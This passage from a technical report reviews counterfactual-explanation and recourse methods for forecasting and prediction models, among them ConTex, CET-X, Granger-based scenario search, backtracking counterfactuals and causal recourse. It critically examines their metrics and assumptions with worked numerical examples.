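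They also dispense with a new search for each window. ConTex is itself a neural network, trained once for each forecasting model. Its inputs are a window, the current forecast and a short description of the target band, and it returns two numbers for each past time step. The first, m, lies between 0 and 1 and determines where to edit. The second, s, is a positive or negative amount and determines how strongly. The edited window is

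x′ = x + m · s

with the multiplication done separately for each time step. In the two-week example, m = 1 and s = 15 for last week, with m = 0 for the week before, would produce the edit confined to one week.

During training, ConTex adjusts its weights to reduce a sum of four penalties. The first two measure the forecast's distance from the middle of the band and the share of its steps that fall outside the band. The third is the average absolute change to the window, so this method does include a distance term. The fourth is lower when the values of m are concentrated on a few time steps and close to 0 or 1. The preference for short, isolated edits is therefore a design decision. Sparse edits are easier to interpret, as Voets and colleagues say in justifying it, but a real price change or cold spell may well affect every day of a month.

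They compared the methods on four data sets and four forecasting models. For BaseShift, they now added a constant that brought the window's average to the target level. They also improved the retrieval: among training windows whose forecasts satisfied the band best, it picked the one nearest to the real window. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the validity ratios work out as follows:

| Method | Average validity ratio |
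|---|---|
| ConTex | 91.0% |
| Retrieved window | 89.1% |
| Shifted window | 78.0% |
| ForecastCF | 60.6% |

ConTex beat ForecastCF in all 16 combinations. With one model of cash withdrawals, it raised validity from 51.9% to 97.1%. It was also faster on the same data, taking 0.007 seconds per window after about an hour of training, while ForecastCF averaged between 16 and 108 seconds, depending on the target.

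However, ForecastCF made smaller changes in every combination. In the cash-withdrawal case, its average distance was 4.1, compared with 16.0 for ConTex. Voets and colleagues reply that small edits are of little use if they don't reach the target, which is reasonable. But when they trained ConTex to stay closer to the original inputs, its distance fell to 5.9 and its validity to 60.3%. Much of its advantage over ForecastCF therefore comes from making larger changes.

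The simple method of shifting the whole window beat ForecastCF on validity ratio in all 16 combinations, although ForecastCF had won every such comparison in the original paper. The later comparison used different forecasting models, different targets and a different shifting rule, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on how the researchers set up the task.

Retrieval came within one percentage point of ConTex in three combinations and beat it in five. ConTex had a clearer lead in stepwise validity, averaging 0.83 compared with 0.68. Voets and colleagues attribute retrieval's strength to the fact that some windows in the data already met the targets. On one collection of smooth daily series, the retrieved windows fully met the targets with all four models, and with one model they were also less than half as far from the real window as ConTex's edits. ConTex beat retrieval every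 time where few windows met the targets, as with hourly electricity demand.

A retrieved window records something that happened, which is an advantage these scores ignore. The window may come from another cash machine on a busier street, so it may not be feasible for this one, but some combination of causes did produce it. There is no such evidence that an edit from ConTex could occur. Voets and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explicitly enforce plausibility, and rely on the training process and the preference for small edits to keep the results realistic.

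They also plot m as a heat map and present it as a guide to "actionable timesteps". For smooth series, the map highlights the most recent values. In the two-week model, it would highlight last week, because last week's weight in the formula is twice the other week's. The map shows where the forecast is sensitive to its inputs, which is useful for checking a model. But by the definition used for loans, a time step is actionable only if someone can influence it, and ConTex receives no information about whether anyone can.

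### Editing exogenous variables

Advertising and prices are better candidates, and Kinjo built a method called CET-X around variables of this kind. It leaves the recorded sales before the edited period alone and searches for exogenous values z̃ that minimize

sum over t of wₜ · (x̄ₜ − x̂ₜ)² + λ · d(z̃, z)

Here x̄ₜ is the desired value at time t, x̂ₜ is the model's prediction, and z is the set of recorded exogenous values. The weights wₜ determine which periods matter most. Unlike in the formula of Wachter and colleagues, λ weights the distance, so a large λ keeps the edit small and lets the prediction fall short of the target.

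The program edits the exogenous values of the last few periods. It then predicts the first of these periods, feeds that prediction back into the model as if it were a recorded value, predicts the next period, and so on. So an edit to January's advertising can affect the prediction for March both directly and through the predicted sales for January and February. The program uses periods that are already over because Kinjo's main purpose was to investigate why past values turned out as they did.

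Besides choosing which variables the search may change, the user can give each one a separate cost for each period, which could express that a firm finds its budget harder to change than its prices. Kinjo adds a measure of smoothness, on the grounds that firms seldom change prices or budgets abruptly. It adds up, over the edited periods, how much each change differs from the previous change:

smoothness score = sum of |(zₜ₊₂ − zₜ₊₁) − (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)|

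A budget of 100, 110, 120 and 130 scores 0 because it rises by 10 each time. A budget that rose by a million pounds every month would also score 0. A budget of 100, 130, 100 and 130 scores 60 + 60 = 120. Lower scores are better, but the score is only used to check the result. The search minimizes the expression above, which has no smoothness term.

Kinjo first tried the method on artificial data with a known rule:

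xₜ = 0.6 · xₜ₋₁ + 0.2 · z₁ + 0.5 · z₂ + noise

where z₁ and z₂ are the previous period's values of two exogenous variables. In a linear model with squared distances, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best edit directly. If only one period can change, all the weight is on the next value and the prediction is 1 below its target, the formula reduces to

edit to z₁ = 0.2 / (0.2² + 0.5² + λ), and edit to z₂ = 0.5 / (0.2² + 0.5² + λ)

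With λ at 0.1, the edits are 0.51 and 1.28 and close 74% of the gap. With λ at 3, they are 0.06 and 0.15 and close 9%. The second variable always changes 2.5 times as much as the first because its coefficient is 2.5 times as large.

Over several periods, the program's edits were mostly close to the exact solution, although the errors were larger when only the final period counted. Kinjo then repeated the search along the whole series and averaged the edits. In the latest period, the average change was 1.72 for the second variable and 0.72 for the first, a ratio of 2.4. With each step further back, the average edit shrank to about 0.58 of its size, close to the 0.6 in the rule. So the edits recovered the model's structure well. In a second simulation, where the squares of the exogenous variables mattered, the average edits were close to zero because the program had to raise a variable in some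 cases and lower it in others.

These simulations are a favourable setting because Kinjo drew the exogenous values at random, so those values shared no cause with the target.

Kinjo's real data are 61 monthly figures from Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term. Kinjo forecast searches for "sake" from earlier searches for "sake", "washoku" (Japanese cuisine) and "nabe" (hot pot). The program then edited the washoku and nabe figures over four months so that the predicted sake searches rose to a chosen level. It raised the washoku figures steadily when it could change only those, and made most of the increase in the latest month when it could change only the nabe figures. Kinjo concludes that making Japanese cuisine more available over time would raise sake sales in the long run, and that hot pot would raise them immediately.

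This advice goes well beyond the data, which contain neither sales nor any measure of availability. A restaurant chain can only try to increase even searches, for instance by advertising, and the model includes no information on how searches respond to that. Kinjo also observes that searches for sake and hot pot have a similar seasonal pattern. If cold weather makes people look for both, hot-pot searches will help predict sake searches even if promoting hot pot sells no sake.

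The edits don't support a simple recommendation. When the program could change both terms, it began with washoku at a low level and raised it later. Across the whole period, the edit to washoku four months back averaged +0.3 but ranged from −3.3 to +4.6, so in some months the edit reduced searches. The largest edit to washoku, two months back, was +4.9. Kinjo's chart of standardized series suggests that these figures are in standard deviations. If so, the largest edit is greater than the full range of washoku figures in the data.

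Medical forecasts use variables that are much closer to actions. *COMET* (Wang, Samsten and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to forecasts of patients' blood glucose from several variables. According to *Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks* (Meyer, 2025), COMET edits inputs such as insulin, carbohydrates and exercise. *Thesis defence* (Stockholm University, 2024), the announcement of Wang's doctoral defence, describes this part of Wang's work as a gradient-based method with constraints specific to diabetes patients.

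Meyer's own method edits the same kinds of input and applies three explicit constraints. It clips every value to a range that clinicians consider safe, penalizes departures from the nearest recorded sequence of treatments, and penalizes changes at times when no treatment, meal or exercise takes place. In the previous section's terms, the second constraint concerns plausibility, while the other two bring the edit closer to being actionable. On one set of diabetes data, Meyer reports 78% adherence to the clinical constraints with an average input change of 1.5%. The constraints can rule out a dangerous dose, but the predicted effect of a permitted dose still comes from a model trained on past records.

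### Choosing among likely futures

The most practical case comes from a factory in Brazil where the food company M. Dias Branco removes odours from its products under a vacuum. If the vacuum breaks, the food may smell. In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, Zuin and Veloso (2024) used 33 measurements, taken every three seconds over several months, to forecast the pressure 30 seconds ahead. When they forecast a break, they searched for a future in which the pressure would recover.

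Their method keeps the past inputs fixed and varies the future ones. For each input, they trained models to forecast quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a value that the input should stay below 90% of the time. The training loss for this quantile is nine times as large for a guess that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. A scenario consists of one quantile for each variable at each of the ten steps, or about 330 numbers. Choosing 0.5 everywhere sets every input to its median forecast, while choosing 0.9 for a temperature assumes that it will be unusually high.

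A genetic algorithm then searches for a scenario. It starts with 200 candidates, calculates the pressure forecast for each, and forms new candidates by combining and randomly altering the better ones. It favours candidates whose forecast is near the target, whose inputs resemble the present ones and whose course is likely given past data. In the published example, Zuin and Veloso set a target of 5.0 pascals (a unit of pressure) and accepted anything between 4.0 and 6.0. The algorithm found a scenario with a forecast of 5.87. In 28 of 30 runs, it found a scenario that met the constraints.

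Zuin and Veloso call an intervention "feasible" if it stays consistent with past values, so that the edited series follows the distribution in the records. This report calls that plausibility. The quantile models describe how the inputs vary in the factory's normal operation, not what the operators can change. A scenario with colder cooling water than usual may be quite likely, but the operators still need a way to cool the water, and opening a valve to do so may disturb other measurements that the scenario leaves at their usual values. The specialists look through the scenarios afterwards for one they can act on. Zuin and Veloso give the published scenario a likelihood of 42.9%, calculated from how far the chosen quantiles lie from 0.5. This figure measures how ordinary the scenario is, not the chance that the operators can restore the vacuum.

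To decide which inputs should help to forecast which others, they use a Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger. For a pair of variables A and B, they train two models to forecast B:

- forecast of B from past values of B
- forecast of B from past values of B and past values of A

If the second model is significantly more accurate, A "Granger-causes" B. The test measures whether A contains useful information about the future of B that B's own past lacks, not what would happen to B if someone changed A. If a leak affects a gauge near the pump first and the main pressure a few seconds later, the gauge will Granger-cause the main pressure, but forcing its needle back to the normal position won't repair the leak. Zuin and Veloso nevertheless describe the significant pairs as causal relationships. There are 1,056 ordered pairs among 33 variables, and at their 5% threshold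 about 50 would pass by chance even if no variable helped to predict any other. They mention no correction for this.

Their forecasting model explained about half of the variation in pressure in the main comparison. They also found that such models tended to underestimate extreme values when the training data contained few of them. This is a serious limitation because the tool is meant for the moments just before a vacuum break, which is an extreme event. The factory's specialists were enthusiastic, and according to the paper they learned new patterns and developed countermeasures. None of the other methods had this much contact with practitioners. But the paper doesn't report the number of vacuum breaks before and after the countermeasures, so readers can't tell whether they worked.

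### What the scores measure

None of these studies reports what happened after somebody carried out a suggested change. To compute a validity ratio, the researchers put the edited window back into the forecasting model and check the new forecast against the band. They calculate proximity, compactness and smoothness from only the numbers in the original and edited windows. Kinjo's linear simulation is the closest to an exception, because the rule that produced the data was known. However, its inputs were random numbers, so nobody had to find a way to change them.

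A high score doesn't require a good forecasting model, because the score depends on whether the edits move the model's output. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one network's average error on the share prices was 9.4 times that of a simple benchmark such as repeating the previous value. ForecastCF still achieved a validity ratio of 93.3% with that network, among the higher figures for any data set other than the cash withdrawals and tourism.

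An accurate model can also mislead. The model trained on the baker's records correctly forecasts higher sales in weeks when the price is £10 than in weeks when it is £8. If the baker wants a higher forecast, a program will suggest raising the price from £8 to £10. The edit has a validity of 100%, it occurs in the data, and it changes a single variable that the baker controls completely. But the baker would sell, on average, 20 fewer cakes a week by charging £10 every week than by charging £8 every week.

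## From a change in the past to an action in the future

The baker could at least set next week's price, but nobody can carry out an edit to an input window, however good the model is, because the weeks in it are over. The shop's edit, from 100 units to 110, must therefore mean something other than "sell ten more this week". People can interpret it in three ways.

| Reading | What someone who adopts it claims | What has to be true |
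|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The forecast was 100 and not 106 because the model read sales of 100 and not 110. | The model returns 106 for an input of 110. |
| Historical claim | If the shop had sold 110 units this week, it would have sold about 106 next week. | Real sales would have followed the model's formula, given whatever raised them to 110. |
| Plan | If the manager acts to sell ten more units in the coming week, the shop will sell about six more in the week after. | Such an action exists, and sales that result from it carry over as the formula implies. |

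Running the model once settles the diagnosis. The historical claim is about customers, and it can be true even if nobody could have brought about the extra sales, since better weather might have done so. A plan requires an action someone can take, but it involves no claim about last week, so a manager could have a good plan without knowing what would have happened. Kinjo's edits to past search figures started as a diagnosis, and the advice about promoting hot pot turned them into a plan without any new evidence.

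### The premises between an explanation and advice

Karimi and colleagues criticise a chain of reasoning that they find behind much advice based on counterfactual explanations. It goes from what would have had to be true in the past (retrodiction) to what should be true in the future (prediction), then to what should be done (recommendation). Applied to the shop, the reasoning is that this week's sales would have had to be 110, so next week's sales should be 110, so the manager should do whatever sells ten more.

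Moving from past to future assumes that the world will work next week as it did last week. Karimi and colleagues say in a footnote that their equations can be used to answer both "what would have been" and "what will be" questions, provided that the laws governing the world are stationary, meaning that the structural equations don't change over time. If a rival shop opens on Monday and wins over half of the new customers, a week with sales of 110 may no longer lead to one with 106.

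Stationary laws aren't enough, however. To find the result of an action A for someone with input x, Karimi and colleagues compute

new input = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here F is the set of equations that turns unobserved factors into inputs, F⁻¹ recovers those factors from the real input, and F_A is the same set of equations after the action. The calculation therefore carries over last week's unobserved factors as well as the laws. If one of those factors was rain, the calculation assumes rain next week too, which may be wrong even if rain always reduces sales by the same amount.

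Going from "should be" to "should be done" requires two more assumptions, which Karimi and colleagues list. The first is that the input edit translates directly into actions that produce the edited input. This fails when an action also changes other inputs. The second is that larger edits are always harder to make. But a shop might find it easier to sell 30 extra units in one clearance sale than five extra units in each of four weeks. If both edits reached the target, a search that minimized squared changes would still return the four-week edit.

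### Two ways to imagine a different past

The historical claim also leaves open how the shop came to sell 110 units. In a structural causal model, the equations and the unobserved factors determine sales, so sales could have been different only if the equations or those factors had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) starts from this dilemma.

Most philosophers have followed Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, in keeping earlier conditions fixed. A "small miracle" brings about the imagined event, and only later events change. If someone had dropped a glass, it would have hit the ground, but it doesn't follow that anything earlier would have been different. Counterfactuals that reason from an event to a change in what came before it are called backtracking, and Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow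 of Time*, summarises Lewis as claiming that they are usually false. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, objects that Lewis's analysis often fails to give this result for irreversible processes. Structural causal models avoid part of this dispute by replacing the miracle with an intervention, which overrides the equation for one variable and leaves that variable's causes unchanged.

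Backtracking instead keeps every equation and changes the unobserved factors until they produce the imagined event. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard example. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. If an intervention stops the first rifleman from firing, the court has still given its order, so the second rifleman fires and the prisoner dies. Under backtracking, the first rifleman could have held fire only because the court gave no order, so the second doesn't fire either and the prisoner lives.

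The same thing happens with sales. Suppose that the shop's sales have two unobserved components:

- This week's sales := 100 + lasting demand + passing demand
- Next week's sales := 100 + lasting demand + new passing demand

Lasting demand might come from a new housing estate nearby, and passing demand from the weather. The two are independent and each averages zero. Lasting demand accounts for 60% of the variation in weekly sales, so on average 60% of any difference from 100 carries over to the next week. The best straight-line forecast from a single week is 40 + 0.6 × this week's sales, which is the shop's model.

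This week both components were zero. If the shop had sold 110 units instead of 100, its average sales next week would have depended on the source of the other ten:

| How sales reach 110 | Lasting demand | Passing demand | Average sales next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on sales, causes unchanged | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Backtracking to a lasting cause | +10 | 0 | 110 |
| Backtracking to a passing cause | 0 | +10 | 100 |
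| Backtracking to both, in proportion to their usual variation | +6 | +4 | 106 |

Backtracking gives several answers because several histories lead to 110. To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution P_B(u* | u), which specifies how likely each alternative set of background factors u* is, given the real set u. The modeller has to supply this distribution. In their worked example, which uses normal distributions, one of two possible causes accounts on average for a share r/(1 + r) of the change, where r is its variance in P_B divided by the other's. If the variances are proportional to the usual variation in the shop, r is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the share is 0.6, as in the last row.

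So the model's forecast of 106 is a backtracking answer. It is right on average for weeks in which sales happened to reach 110. A manager considering a one-week promotion needs the effect of an intervention on the promotion, with the weather and the housing estate unchanged. If the promotion sells ten extra units and creates no lasting demand, average sales return to 100 the week after. The model will still forecast 106, because its input doesn't distinguish bargain hunters from new residents. A loyalty scheme that created ten units of lasting demand would raise average sales to 110, four above the forecast.

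Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly hold that recourse requires interventions, and they recommend backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. The explanations of Wachter and colleagues use neither interventions nor backtracking, since they hold all other inputs at their recorded values regardless of the causal relationships between them. Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether someone means an interventional or a backtracking counterfactual. In psychological experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people backtracked more often when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most didn't when asked about its effects.

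Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, which makes it easier to apply to ordinary records but unsuitable for planning. If advertising and sales always rise and fall together, advertising may increase sales, sales revenue may pay for advertising, or Christmas may increase both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that three such models give identical backtracking answers, but more advertising would increase sales only in the first.

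### A second attempt at the exam

Even the right intervention, applied to last week, doesn't quite answer the planner's question, because the plan takes place in a new week. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that earlier methods treat the result of recourse as what would have happened to the same person in the same circumstances. Their main example is a student who fails an exam and takes it again two weeks later:

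score = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

X is 1 if the student attended the teaching assistants' office hours and 0 otherwise. The other three are unobserved, independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The pass mark is 1.

One student did not attend office hours and scored 0. If the student had attended, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been exactly 1, a pass. But only ability stays the same for the second attempt, while stress and sleep take new random values. Given the first score, the second score after attending office hours has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so the student has a 50% chance of passing. Without attending, the student would still have a 29% chance. Attending therefore raises the chance of passing the second attempt by 21 percentage points, whereas in the exact counterfactual it turns a certain fail into a certain pass.

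A counterfactual about the past can also be too pessimistic about the future. A student who scored −3 without office hours would have scored −2 with them and still failed. If the student attends office hours and tries again, the chance of passing is about 14%, because some of the first result was probably bad luck.

Knowing more about the person changes the probability again. The student who scored 0 might have above-average ability (a value of 1) and have come to the exam tired and stressed. Someone who knew this would put the chance of passing after office hours at about 92%. (The paper gives 0.76 because its calculation omits the factor of 2 on ability.) A bank or university rarely has such information, so Plečko and colleagues base their calculation on the recorded inputs.

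They call the condition that makes this possible post-recourse stability. For each variable i, they split the unobserved factors Uᵢ into a fixed part Fᵢ, such as ability, and a variable part Vᵢ, such as sleep. With a star for the values after the action, the condition is

- U*ᵢ = Uᵢ for every variable i that the action does not affect
- F*ᵢ = Fᵢ, and P(V*ᵢ = v | F*ᵢ = f) = P(Vᵢ = v | Fᵢ = f), for every other variable i that the action does not set directly

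Stability means that the factors behind unaffected variables stay as they were. For affected variables, the fixed part of those factors stays the same, and the variable part comes from the same distribution as before. Students may sleep better or worse the second time, but not worse on average. If the prospect of a second failure typically raised stress by 1 and lowered sleep by 1, stability would fail. Average scores with office hours would then be −1 instead of 1, which is lower than the average of 0 for students who never attended. Practice can also violate stability by raising scores, when people do better on a test simply because they have taken it before.

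The requirement that unaffected variables keep their current values is reasonable for a student's background over two weeks, but it suits forecasting less well. A campaign doesn't affect the temperature, so if temperature is one of the model's inputs, the requirement means assuming that next week will be as warm as this week. A shop would have to replace this week's temperature with a weather forecast.

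Plečko and colleagues prove that, under stability, each affected variable has the same distribution after the action as before it, for any given values of its direct causes. If the causal diagram is right and there are no hidden confounders, ordinary records then show how a whole group would do, but not how closely each person's result after the action follows their result before it. The method needs a rank correlation to describe this link. At 1, everyone keeps the same place relative to others with the same causes, and at 0 the first result contains no information about the second. Users can't estimate this correlation from records with one entry per person, so they have to try several values.

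With paired data, which record the same person's inputs before and after an action, researchers can test the assumptions and estimate ρ, the correlation between the person's unexplained deviations before and after. With enough pairs, a program can learn to predict the later values directly, even when stability fails. In a linear model, including the earlier deviation in the prediction reduces the unavoidable squared error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ². A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by 64%.

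Banks would collect such pairs only from people they had refused, and the method has to allow for this selection. A shop has a similar problem if it runs campaigns only after bad weeks. Under the shop's formula, average sales rise to 94 after a week with sales of 90, so simply comparing sales before and after a campaign would attribute to it a four-unit increase that would have happened anyway.

Plečko and colleagues ran three tests with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit:

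- With the real records, they simulated a rise in the share of accounts never in arrears to 85% and a fall in the ratio of balance to credit limit to 20%. Each person's possible results spread out more as the assumed rank correlation fell from 1 to 0.7.
- They then generated artificial pairs from a model fitted to the records, and repeated their test of the assumptions 100 times with 500 pairs each. It behaved as it should when the assumptions were true, and usually gave strong evidence against them when everyone's rank had risen.
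- In the case where ranks rose, learning directly from pairs came closest to the true distribution of results for 50 test applicants. A method that ignored people's earlier values did worse, and the method that wrongly assumed stability did worst.

No applicant in these data followed any advice. The tests show that the methods recover what the researchers built into the simulation, but they don't show how much of a real borrower's situation persists.

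### Advice that goes out of date

Stability allows for luck but not for a trend, and many actions take long enough for a trend to matter. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study advice that someone receives at time t and completes at t + τ. Their applicant, Alice, hears that a degree would get her a loan and needs years to finish one. They look for the cheapest change θ for which the model's average output will be favourable when the change takes effect:

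minimize the average cost of θ, subject to E[h(x̂ at time t + τ)] ≥ 1/2

where h is the model's score and x̂ is the person's input after the action.

If the inputs follow a stationary process, whose averages and patterns of variation stay the same over time, the best advice for a group of similar people stays the best however long the delay. If one input steadily declines, the necessary change grows with the delay. Asking for more than the minimum change helps only up to a point, since De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed safety margin, some trend will make the advice fail. Their proof constructs a trend that subtracts exactly what the advice adds, so it doesn't show how often real trends do this. Advice for one particular person is also limited because, as in the student's case, nobody can calculate that person's exact future outcome unless the unobserved factors don't vary at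 all.

They also derive a limit on the decay for linear models, including models that a lender retrains in the meantime:

average change in score ≤ k√d · (E‖β at t + τ − β at t‖ + E‖x̂ at t + τ − x̂ at t‖)

Here β is the list of the model's weights, d is the number of inputs, no input or weight is larger than k in absolute value, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. (The factor k√d appears only on the first term in the main text, but on both terms in the proof.) With four inputs, k = 1 and an unchanged model, an average drift of 0.1 in the inputs can change the score by at most 0.2 on average, and possibly by much less.

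For their more realistic tests, De Toni and colleagues added artificial trends to three data sets and simulated 100 time steps. The table gives validity at step 50, the end of the records used to fit the causal models, and at step 100. The two methods that ignore time include a small safety margin.

| Data | No causes, no time | Causes, no time | Causes and a forecast of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
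| Loans | 92% → 13% | 92% → 15% | 82% → 72% |
| Reoffending | 100% → 43% | 100% → 87% | 100% → 78% |
| Income | 99% → 88% | 98% → 97% | 98% → 96% |

In the loan data, where the trend pushed incomes down, the forecasting method recommended changes that included income, while the others left it out. Its 72% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so it was unreliable. In the reoffending data, the forecasting method underestimated the trend and did worse than the causal method that ignored time. When the researchers gave it the true process instead of an estimate, it reached 100% on both data sets.

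The speed of decay depends on trends the researchers chose, so the fall from 92% to 15% can't be used to predict the decay for real loans. They had no records of the same people reapplying. The reoffending test is also a poor model of advice, because the only input it treated as changeable was the number of previous offences, which nobody can reduce.

A seasonal campaign is a simpler case of the same problem. Suppose that a shop sells 100 units a week in June and wants to sell 106, and that a campaign adds 10. In October the shop sells only 90 without a campaign, so the same campaign brings sales to 100 and misses the target. The manager can forecast October sales without a campaign and then look for a campaign that adds 16. De Toni and colleagues warn that recalculating advice later doesn't help Alice, because a new recommendation would take more years to carry out. Recalculating would help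 a shop that can arrange a campaign in a few days.

But if the campaign advertises cold drinks, it may add ten units in June and only two in October. A manager who still assumes ten will overestimate October sales with the campaign, even with a perfect forecast of ordinary October sales. Whether the laws are stationary then depends on how the manager writes them down. "The campaign adds ten units" stops being true in autumn, but "the campaign adds ten units in warm months and two in cool ones" can hold all year. A shop that has advertised only in June cannot learn the cool-month effect from its own records.

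## When an action changes more than the edited input

Advice that arrives in time can still fail if the action changes inputs that the edit left unchanged. Anyone who turns an edited input directly into advice assumes that a person can change one input while the rest stay the same. Plečko and colleagues call this the assumption of independently manipulable features. According to Karimi and colleagues, it holds only if the inputs don't affect one another, or if the person actively keeps the others fixed. Keeping an input fixed can take effort, which isn't counted in the edit because the input's value doesn't change. For example, an applicant who has to earn more without spending more must turn down every new expense that comes with a better job.

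### When an action reproduces the edit

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the edited inputs produces exactly the edited input, in general, if and only if those inputs have no descendants among the others. A variable's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through a chain of other variables. The proof considers what happens to each input:

- An input that the person acts on takes its new value, because the person sets it.
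- An input that the action doesn't affect keeps its old value, because its causes and the unobserved factors behind it are the same as before.
- A descendant takes a new value, because at least one of its causes has changed.

The edit leaves the descendants of the changed variables (the variables they causally affect) as they were, so changing those variables in real life generally produces the edited input only if they have no descendants. There are exceptions, such as when an effect starts only above a threshold that the change doesn't reach. A person who doesn't reach the edited input may still get the loan if the side effects happen to help.

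In a forecasting model's input window, every value except the latest may affect a later one. The shop's two-week model, for example, multiplies last week's sales by 0.6 and the sales of the week before by 0.3. To raise the forecast by nine units by changing only the older week, a program would add 30 units to that week, since 0.3 × 30 = 9. But if half of any extra sales recur the following week, 15 extra units would have been enough, because they would have led to another 7.5 units last week, and 0.3 × 15 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 9.

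### Savings that help and spending that hurts

Karimi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that grants a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If only one input may change, the edit is a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Now suppose that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary:

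balance := 0.3 × salary + other factors

Each extra dollar of salary then adds one dollar to the total directly and another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 dollars through the balance. A raise of $10,000 closes the gap, because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The salary edit was a raise two and a half times as large. The balance edit needs no correction, because in this model the balance doesn't affect the salary and so has no descendants.

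This applicant could still get the loan if the savings were ignored. A salary of $100,000 would raise the balance to $32,500 and put the applicant $37,500 over the threshold. The harm is unnecessary effort, or perhaps giving up on a target that looks out of reach. The equation also leaves out time. At a saving rate of 30%, it takes a year on the higher salary to save the extra $3,000.

Side effects can also work against the applicant. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 falls short by 0.5, so the edit adds 0.5 to income. But if spending rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of income, income rises to 1.5 and spending to 0.75. The lender refuses again because the difference is only 0.75.

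Each extra unit of income increases the difference by 1 − α, so the rise has to be

required rise in income = 0.5 / (1 − α)

With α at 0.5, this is 1, which takes income to 2 and spending to 1. With α at 0.9, it is 5, ten times the edit. If α is 1 or more, spending rises at least as fast as income and no raise will ever be enough. (The constraint displayed in the paper has a sign error, but its solution is correct.)

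### Computing one person's counterfactual

To predict what an action would do for a particular person, Karimi and colleagues use a standard three-step calculation, which the expression F_A(F⁻¹(x)) abbreviates. The result is called a structural counterfactual. For the applicant who gets a raise to $85,000, the steps are:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Saving 30% of $75,000 accounts for $22,500 of the balance, so other factors contribute the remaining $2,500.
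2. Apply the action. Replace the equation for salary with salary := 85,000, and leave the equation for the balance as it is.
3. Recompute the affected inputs. The new balance is 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

When the unobserved factors are simply added on, as here, there is a shortcut for every input that the person doesn't act on:

new value = old value + g(new causes) − g(old causes)

where g is the part of the equation that depends on the observed causes. For the balance, this gives 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000.

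The unobserved factors have to be inferred from the situation before the action. Plečko and colleagues show why with a lender that considers four yes-or-no features and approves applicants who have at least three. One applicant has none and plans to acquire the first and fourth. The third feature requires both the first feature and a favourable unobserved factor, which half of all people have. Because the applicant lacks the first feature, their lack of the third is no evidence about that factor. The action therefore gives them a 50% chance of also gaining the third feature, and with it the approval. Someone who applied the action first, and then treated the third feature as still absent, would wrongly calculate a zero chance of approval.

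### The cheapest action instead of the nearest input

With this calculation, a program can search for actions directly. Karimi and colleagues call the approach recourse through minimal interventions:

minimize cost(A; x), subject to a favourable decision for F_A(F⁻¹(x)), with A among the available actions

The size of an action now counts only the changes the person makes directly, not their side effects. In the loan example, Karimi and colleagues divide the change in each variable acted on by that variable's range. By this measure, raising the balance by $5,000 is about twice as large an action as raising the salary by $10,000, although the higher salary also changes the balance. The smallest action can never be larger than a successful action taken from an edit, because the search includes that action.

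Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. For the 32-year-old whose nearest counterfactual was to be 38 with the same loan, it recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. According to the fitted equations, the smaller loan would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. The recommended action took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 people with unfavourable decisions, actions based on edits took on average 39% more effort than minimal interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. But the researchers assumed the causal diagram and fitted straight-line equations to the records, so these reductions in effort are real only if that causal model is roughly right.

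Setting a variable overrides its usual causes, but some actions only add to it. Someone who borrows $5,000 from relatives can add it to their balance and go on saving as before. Karimi and colleagues model this as an additive intervention, which shifts a variable but keeps its equation. They leave actions that change several inputs at once to later work. For example, taking a new job might raise someone's income and reset their years in the job to zero. The new job causes both changes, so an arrow from income to years in the job would be wrong. With that arrow, the model would also predict a reset after an ordinary raise.

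### The same steps for a time series

*Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) applies the three steps to whole time series. One example is a model that predicts a person's sleep stage from a recording of their breathing. Suppose it classifies a 60-year-old as awake, and someone wants to know what breathing would have led it to predict deep sleep. Older people tend to breathe less regularly and to lie awake more, so age is a confounder, and an ordinary search may return breathing typical of a younger person.

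The neural network CounTS first infers hidden factors from the recording and the prediction. Some factors, such as age, stay constant, while others vary over the recording. CounTS then replaces the recording with a candidate recording and recomputes the prediction with the hidden factors unchanged. It adjusts the candidate step by step to make the desired prediction as likely as possible.

Yan and Wang score the results mainly by dividing the change to the part of the input that should change by the change to the part that should stay the same. In a test with artificial series of 12 values, only the first six affected the label. In tests on overnight recordings from over 5,000 patients, the program had to change the predicted stage of one 30-second segment and leave its neighbour unchanged. The table also shows how often the edited series produced the desired prediction.

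| Method | Artificial series: ratio, success | Sleep recordings: ratio, success |
|---|---|---|
| CounTS | 1.33, 70.3% | 1.34, 88.9% |
| CounteRGAN, a generative neural network | 1.25, 78.8% | 1.18, 87.4% |
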